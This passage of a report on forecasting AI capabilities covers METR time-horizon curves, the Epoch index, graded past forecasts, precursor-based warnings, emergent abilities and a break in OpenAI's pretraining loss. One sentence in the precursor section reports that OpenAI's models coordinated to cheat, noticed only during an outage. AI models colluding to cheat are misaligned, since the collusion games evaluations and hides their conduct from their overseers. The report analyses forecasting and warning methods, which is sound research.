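The choice of curve also affects the estimated time horizon. METR's formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which tends to lengthen the 50% time horizon and shorten the 80% one. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though better results should not make a model look less capable. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable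 curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% ones by up to 100%.

METR also found that an extra term in its fit had made all the curves too flat. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Most of these alternatives stay inside the published intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide. A forecast that starts only from the middle of an interval is therefore much less certain than it looks.

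### What human time measures

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, which could bend to fit the data but could never slope downwards:

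ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here α is the AI system's ability, and all systems share the slope β and the curve f. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with the same slope for every system.

The fitted curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. In that range, tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for an AI. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two look equal on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

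To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their methods did better than a shared-slope version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the critique hardly changes the latest estimates. But it does affect how much forecasters can learn from the earlier part of the trend, because some of the growth in those years was across the flat stretch.

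Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each system's ability, α, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, α matched METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on these tasks, but the claim that this ability corresponds to a particular number of hours is weaker.

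That conversion matters most where nobody has data. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour time horizon would grow to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in about 20 months. But if the curve flattens again beyond 40 hours, a model that can do week-long tasks might need only a small improvement to do year-long ones. If it steepens, time horizons could stay near a week for a long time while ability keeps rising at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the same straight line.

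Human time can also be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed. Other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. The method is better suited to cyberattacks, where AISI uses it, than to dangers for which nobody has shown that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

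### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests into one scale also avoids the 100% ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with the same kind of statistics that Nguyen and Fithian used. It estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability score for each model from the models' results, without using the time humans take to complete tasks.

Researchers can compare the difficulty of two tests by using models that have taken both. If one model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the gap shows how much harder the new test is. If a later model scores 60% on the new test, researchers can place it on the same scale as the older models, even if it never took the old one. The index can therefore continue after individual tests saturate, as long as some models have taken both the new test and an earlier one.

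Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The order was different on the indexes for individual subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Because a single number can hide uneven abilities, forecasters should not assume that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improves at the same rate as their ability in mathematics.

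The index covers more kinds of ability than the time horizon, but a score of 166 doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work, whereas a time horizon of 40 hours describes a task that people can imagine. Forecasters can extend the index's trend to 180, but they have no direct way to tell what a model with that score could do or whether it would be dangerous.

Both scales also give most weight to work that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models specifically for those subjects, and automatic checking makes that training easier. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

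### Clean tasks and messy work

Some forecasters use time horizons to predict much more than success at programming tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But METR's tasks, like those in most AI tests, are clearer and easier to score than most real work.

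METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

The human times overstate the models' ability in another way. METR's contractors start each task with little background, as new employees would. Someone who already knows the project might finish a two-hour task much sooner. A model with a two-hour time horizon can therefore replace less than two hours of that person's work.

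METR's November update, which reported a time horizon of a working week, also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

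Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between tests and ordinary work. He compares time horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI systems doing the work of the companies' own staff. At an 80% success rate, the METR-scale horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam did not have METR measurements for all of these models, so he used time horizons estimated from their scores on Epoch's index. Errors in that conversion may account for part of the gap.

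Naam reports that the gap between ability on the tests and ability at real work is widening. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend, if extended, would predict. Forecasters could allow for a constant gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, ability at real work would follow about 18 months behind ability on the tests. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a separate trend, but they make a fixed delay of 18 months a risky assumption. Forecasting when AI will be able to do a messy job therefore requires repeated measurements of messy work.

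## How earlier projections compared with what happened

For several years, forecasters have published predictions about AI for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing the predictions with what happened gives a rough idea of how wrong a projection can be, and in which direction.

### Scoring a projection fairly

"The puppy will soon jump much higher" is so vague a prediction that it can hardly fail. The family could check a prediction that has a date, a fixed measure and an interval, such as "On 1 June, over the same kind of hurdle, the puppy will clear between 60 and 75 cm, with 80% probability." If they make many such predictions, about 80% of the results should fall inside the intervals. They also have to list the predictions in advance and count them all, or they will tend to remember the ones that came true.

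Forecast errors are easiest to compare when expressed as time. If a family expected a puppy to reach 70 cm in six months and it took nine, the puppy grew at 6/9, or 67%, of the predicted pace. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

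### Three growth rates for cyberattacks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, an estimate AISI had made in November. AISI called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

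In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' time horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

The two doubling times soon lead to very different projections. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example, with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes when it can use 2.5 million tokens per task. Extending that figure at each rate gives:

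| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon after one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Time horizon after two years | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Wait until it reaches 8 hours | 39 months | 23 months |

In July 2026, less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI put the leading models at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit, already above both one-year figures. But the comparison exaggerates the growth because Sonnet 4.5 was not one of the best models at cyberattacks, as AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The same article describes the advances of April 2026 as some of the largest AISI had seen since it began testing.

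AISI can't tell exactly how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so the results don't show whether either model could have handled much longer tasks. AISI also has few timings of people doing those six tasks.

The trend is also based on a small number of models. AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time to check whether any single model was responsible for it, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows the line fits the earlier models well, but it doesn't account for a change in the rate. AISI says the curve is not a prediction or a fixed law. In May, it could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

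In July, AISI reported that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI did not convert this into months, but a 60% steeper slope would divide the doubling time by 1.6, shortening it from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Even a correct forecast of the trend at the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated how quickly a well-funded attacker's capabilities could grow.

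Other researchers had found faster growth before AISI published its eight-month figure. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a June 2025 estimate that cyber time horizons doubled about every five months. At that rate, the best models' 50% time horizon would have grown from 6 minutes in June 2025 to about 18 minutes by February 2026. But according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research measured about three hours for two models released that month.

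The tenfold difference probably comes from how the two studies measured performance. Peters allowed only a single attempt, while Lyptus gave the models two million tokens per task. The studies nearly agree on the rate of progress, with Lyptus putting the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, slightly longer than Peters's estimate. A fair test of Peters's projection would require repeating the original tests on the newer models.

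### An expectation without a date

In November 2025, Carlini wrote that he imagined language models would "soon" be able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), from a security podcast, describes a conference talk he gave within about five months, in which he demonstrated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do this in popular open-source software. A few weeks after the talk, Anthropic announced a newer model that was already identifying hundreds of fixes for critical software.

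Carlini was right about the direction, but "soon" is too vague to score, since he could have claimed success after five months or after two years. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep and Sonnet 4.5 had each found an unknown flaw before he made the prediction, so the new part was exploiting such flaws. He could have made a failure as easy to recognise as a success by writing, for example, that there was a 75% chance that a model on public sale would find and exploit an unknown flaw in one of 20 named programs for under $1,000 by 30 June 2026.

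A projection can include dates and still be too broad to test well. Willison, in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, quotes Carlini's view from March 2025 that two very different futures were plausible. Language models might do most economically useful mental work better than experts within three to five years, or in five years they might be better only in "normal" ways. Few results would fall outside that range, so people will learn little about Carlini's judgment by checking the projection. It was still an honest statement of uncertainty, and useful to someone who can prepare for both cases.

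### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compares predictions by several groups with 18 months of results. He concludes that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

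Todd includes his own forecasts, some of which he made in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The revenue figures in the table are annualised, meaning they scale up a company's current income to a full year.

| What was forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
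| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had expected more progress than most people on both tests. He had forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and models came close to that more than three years early. He had also forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

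The largest error concerned famous open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, which would give a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an error in the opposite direction, Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. None did, so that forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. If the September solution is correct, McLau's date was nine months too early and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

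Todd gives two reasons why he forecast slower progress than occurred. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score has risen from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 8% after two more years, while doubling it each year gives 16%. Todd says that doubling is the better guide for low scores, and that his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

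Todd's review was more likely to find underestimates because he did it in October 2026, when he could already tell if a forecast for the end of December was too low, but not yet if it was too high. For example, his own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue was still unresolved and may turn out to be too high. This bias cannot explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it could make the errors overall look more one-sided than they are.

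Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. So forecasters mainly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much companies would earn from it.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. It ends with AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare the first part of their scenario with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

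They predicted much faster progress in coding than occurred. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 also overestimated progress on the test, predicting 88% by the end of that year when the result was 81%. But the same respondents expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

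Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally predicted faster progress on tests, but noted that the two views need not go together. Someone could expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, if they think the tests measure progress towards it poorly. Checking their score forecasts would not settle whether they are right about human-level AI.

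In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across all their numerical predictions, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, after a preliminary look at newer data. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect later dates than these because they think the growth of computing power and research staff will slow down.

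The 65% also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. They averaged first within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across categories. This sensibly kept any one category from dominating, but they were choosing the method for grading their own scenario. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75% and the median to 84%.

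The forecasters had to choose which of two predictions to compare with actual progress on METR's 80% time horizon. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected, central version of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly hold them to the published curve, but the corrected version is a better test of the model.

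They also overestimated the accumulated gains from AI's help with AI research, mainly because they had overestimated how much it helped in early 2025. A projection that starts too high can miss even if its growth rate is right. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, well above the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company.

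The scenario's prediction that a leading model of late 2025 could give "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" is harder to grade. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* counts it as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk levels for biology. That is weak evidence, since companies took such precautions without proof of a danger.

The prediction looks accurate for written work. AISI found that models first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in 2024. By late 2025, the best models were up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, however, AI made no significant difference, and far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. Whether forecasts about biology were too slow or too fast therefore depends on whether they are judged by expert-level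 advice or by novices' success in the laboratory.

### Whose predictions people check

People are more likely to revisit forecasts that were famous or strikingly right or wrong than ordinary ones. Complete records reduce this bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field written by investors, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades all of them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. This rate does not measure whether the forecasts usually overestimated or underestimated the speed of progress, and choosing easier questions could have raised it.

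Accuracy also tends to fall as forecasts reach further ahead. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), and judged 7 of its 9 predictions for 2022 completely right, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The samples are small and one person did the grading, but the fall from 78% to 44% in two years is a reason to put wider uncertainty intervals around longer projections.

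An error in a growth rate can make a long projection badly wrong even when its other inputs are good. A reader's comment on the *AI 2027* grading quotes a retrospective on Bio Anchors, Cotra's older model for forecasting AI progress. The model was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing their money would buy. But it assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, and according to the retrospective, the true figure was 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the higher one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

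*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. To guard against changing its standards later, it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. As of mid-2026, it counts three of the major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with the rest undecided. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fall far behind closed ones. AISI found in July that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by only four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

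The underestimates are also less independent than they look. Many forecasters made them at about the same time, before it was clear that the faster progress since 2024 would last. If one change in the trend caused most of the errors, twenty underestimates don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence that forecasters always underestimate progress. The next change could as easily be a slowdown, and forecasters who had just raised their expectations would then overestimate progress.

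On the tests and business measures that people have checked, underestimates since 2025 have been more common than overestimates, and the worst underestimates have been much larger than the worst overestimates. Apart from the mathematics results, predictions of how long something would take have often been within a factor of about two. Progress has run at roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. If most forecasters made their prediction of a three-hour time horizon when Todd made his, they expected it to take 16 months, and it took eight. A forecaster who projects a two-year wait for a dangerous ability should therefore also take seriously a wait of one year, or of three or four. But this range is based mostly on public tests and company revenue, because almost nobody has published dated forecasts of a dangerous ability that others could later check.

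## Why the next model can exceed the projection

A projection extends the recent past, so it fails when the next model differs from earlier ones in a relevant way. Critics of the two-step method mostly accept the evidence from demonstrations about present systems, but they object that a later model may gain a dangerous ability much sooner than the trend implies, and that developers may have no warning.

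### Warning signs that fail

Developers try to catch a dangerous ability early by watching for a precursor capability, an ability they expect to appear first. In the usual procedure, described in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), developers work out how a future system could do harm, choose a precursor, and design a safe test for it. If a model shows the precursor, they stop development or release until they have taken precautions. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for testers to catch it and for the developer to act.

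A dangerous ability may follow its precursor too quickly for the developer to respond. Suppose a developer treats a time horizon of 8 hours as the precursor and 32 hours as dangerous. It tests its models every six months and needs three months to put precautions in place. If a model reaches 8 hours just after a test, the precautions are not in place until nine months later. Going from 8 hours to 32 takes two doublings. If time horizons double every seven months, this takes 14 months and the precautions are always ready in time. If they double every 3.6 months, it takes 7.2 months, and the precautions come too late in 30% of cases, assuming that the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests.

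These thresholds are invented, but both doubling times come from METR's measurements. A developer that set its testing schedule in early 2025 would have had good reason to think the schedule was safe. Monthly tests would solve the problem in this example, but the most informative tests, such as laboratory trials with novices, take much longer than a month. Barnett and Thiergart add that better algorithms can produce a dangerous ability without any increase in the computing power used for training. A schedule based on computing power alone could miss that ability. Some developers' safety frameworks deal with this by counting algorithmic improvements as extra computing power.

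Frequent testing does not help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, which can happen when one change causes both. For example, a new scaffold might improve a model's performance on easy and hard attacks at once. AISI saw something close to this on its two undefended simulated networks, reporting the first success on one in April 2026 and on the other in May. Anyone using success on the first as the warning sign for the second would have had about a month to respond.

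Developers can ensure that the precursor does not appear after the dangerous ability by choosing a precursor that is part of the dangerous task. A model can't complete a long attack unless it can complete each step. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart think that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But a model could become reliable at all the steps at about the same time, so there may be no useful delay between the precursor and the dangerous ability.

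Developers might also choose a precursor that the dangerous ability does not require. AI may not learn easier skills first, as people usually do. GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in an operating system while its research work was still below the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A developer that had treated competent office work as a precursor of such hacking would have had no warning. Watching several precursors reduces the danger. If three precursors each have a 20% chance of failing to appear in time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. The failures would not be independent if one change in training caused them all.

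Testers also can't look for a precursor of a threat that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological dangers that people have missed. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI found out that its models were coordinating to cheat only because of an outage. Monitoring ordinary use can catch such surprises, but the warning helps only if the developer responds adequately, and OpenAI did not.

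Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts find the justifications inadequate, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop. This rule would be drastic, because they believe nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, including that precursor abilities will appear long enough before dangerous ones. One of their reasons, that forecasters of AI capabilities had no track record, has weakened since they gave it in 2024. Forecasters now have a track record on public tests, though hardly any on dangerous abilities.

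### Abilities that appear abruptly

Even a well-chosen precursor gives little warning if abilities jump from absent to strong. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as some kinds of arithmetic, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

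Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were artefacts of scoring, because tests often gave a point only for a completely correct answer. If an answer needs n steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. The table applies this to a 32-step task, the same length as AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones.

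| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A forecaster who watched only the right-hand column would see almost no improvement and then a leap, although the left-hand column shows the same model improving gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many sudden jumps became gradual improvements when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

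Testers can measure success at each step and calculate when the whole task will become feasible, which helps forecasting. The jump in whole-task success (the right-hand column) is still dangerous, because an attacker must complete all 32 steps to take over the network. The calculation also requires testers to know the steps in advance, and it underestimates a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes.

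A specific skill can also appear quite suddenly within a single training run, while the model's general ability to predict text improves smoothly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the timing is predictable for induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. If "blue" followed "seven" earlier in a text, a model with this skill predicts "blue" the next time "seven" appears. Earlier research had found a precursor to induction inside the network, a component that uses information from the token just before the current one.

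Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, with the same settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared first in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Runs that developed the precursor early also developed induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule based on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

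Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the interval contained the true time in all 15 other runs. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Howe tested this with 33 runs in which the training data or the network's design made induction impossible. The precursor caused no false alarms in the simple languages. But in a language where looking back one token was useful for another reason, it caused a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Howe eliminated these errors by raising the alarm only when the precursor and the first faint signs of induction appeared together.

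The fixed warning time did not survive every change either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, made the delay 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule fitted all the data better:

time at which the skill appears ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm.

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the rule predicts that the skill will appear at about step 5,950, and Howe's interval runs from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs of a further test with a new learning rate.

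Howe lists the obstacles to using this method on leading models. Howe's experiments covered one skill in tiny networks trained on a single consumer graphics card. In public models with up to about a billion parameters, the precursor again came before the skill, but there was too little data to forecast individual runs. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of a precursor inside the network. Large developers also train each leading model only once and have no blocked runs for measuring how often an alarm would be false.

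Even if the rule held for a leading model, the warning would be short. If a dangerous skill appeared on day 90 of a training run, the warning would come on about day 76. In those two weeks, a developer could pause the run but could not rebuild its security, and no government could pass a law.

### Changes in how developers train models

Most trends in AI ability are trends in results, which depend on how much computing power and data developers use and on their methods. Any of these can change.

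Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI published this figure in November 2026 for 13 of the models it has trained since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training.

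In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. From 2022 until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.022 means the model typically assigns about 2% more probability to the correct token, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% more.

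Extending the old line from February would have given a fall in loss of about 0.017 by November. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The size of the break is uncertain because few of the 13 models came after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now says the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as before, depending on the fitting method.

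One possible cause is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied the accumulated research, then quickly used computing power that it could not exploit before. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the best explanation so far.

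The results fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that METR thinks it is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

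The next projection depends on which explanation is right. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year. If the backlog is now used up, the coming year may look more like that average than like the 0.156 of recent months. If the cause is lasting, such as AI's help with research, forecasters should extend the new line or even expect it to steepen. Outsiders who extended the published results in January 2026 could not have seen a backlog, and the next model would have exceeded their projection under either explanation.

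The break could also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the measurement was not corrected for this change, it could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat.

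Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If these are scores on Epoch AI's index, as their size suggests, that gap is bigger than the one between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response from Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A forecaster who relied on loss in 2024 would have seen almost no change while ability rose sharply.

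In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports no matching break in Epoch AI's index or a similar one from METR. As a possible explanation, METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that progress on this can raise test scores while barely changing loss. If so, the balance between reducing loss and making better use of tokens would have shifted from one OpenAI model to the next.

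The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the clearest case of a change in method breaking a trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, but nobody could have drawn it before the first reasoning model existed.

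The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. So a new method can speed up progress in some abilities and leave others on the old trend. Several other curves predicted the three accelerating measures nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data how fast future growth will be.

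Forecasters can reduce these surprises by tracking what goes into a model as well as what comes out, as developers already do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders usually see such figures late, if at all. OpenAI, for example, published its loss figures nine months after the break began.

### AI that speeds up AI research

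If AI does some of the research that improves AI, the growth rate can rise. Until recently, the evidence for this was mostly indirect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public study of the question by an outside organisation. For the study, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

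METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

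Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence therefore supports the published figure for the overall acceleration better than it supports the claim that AI caused most of it.

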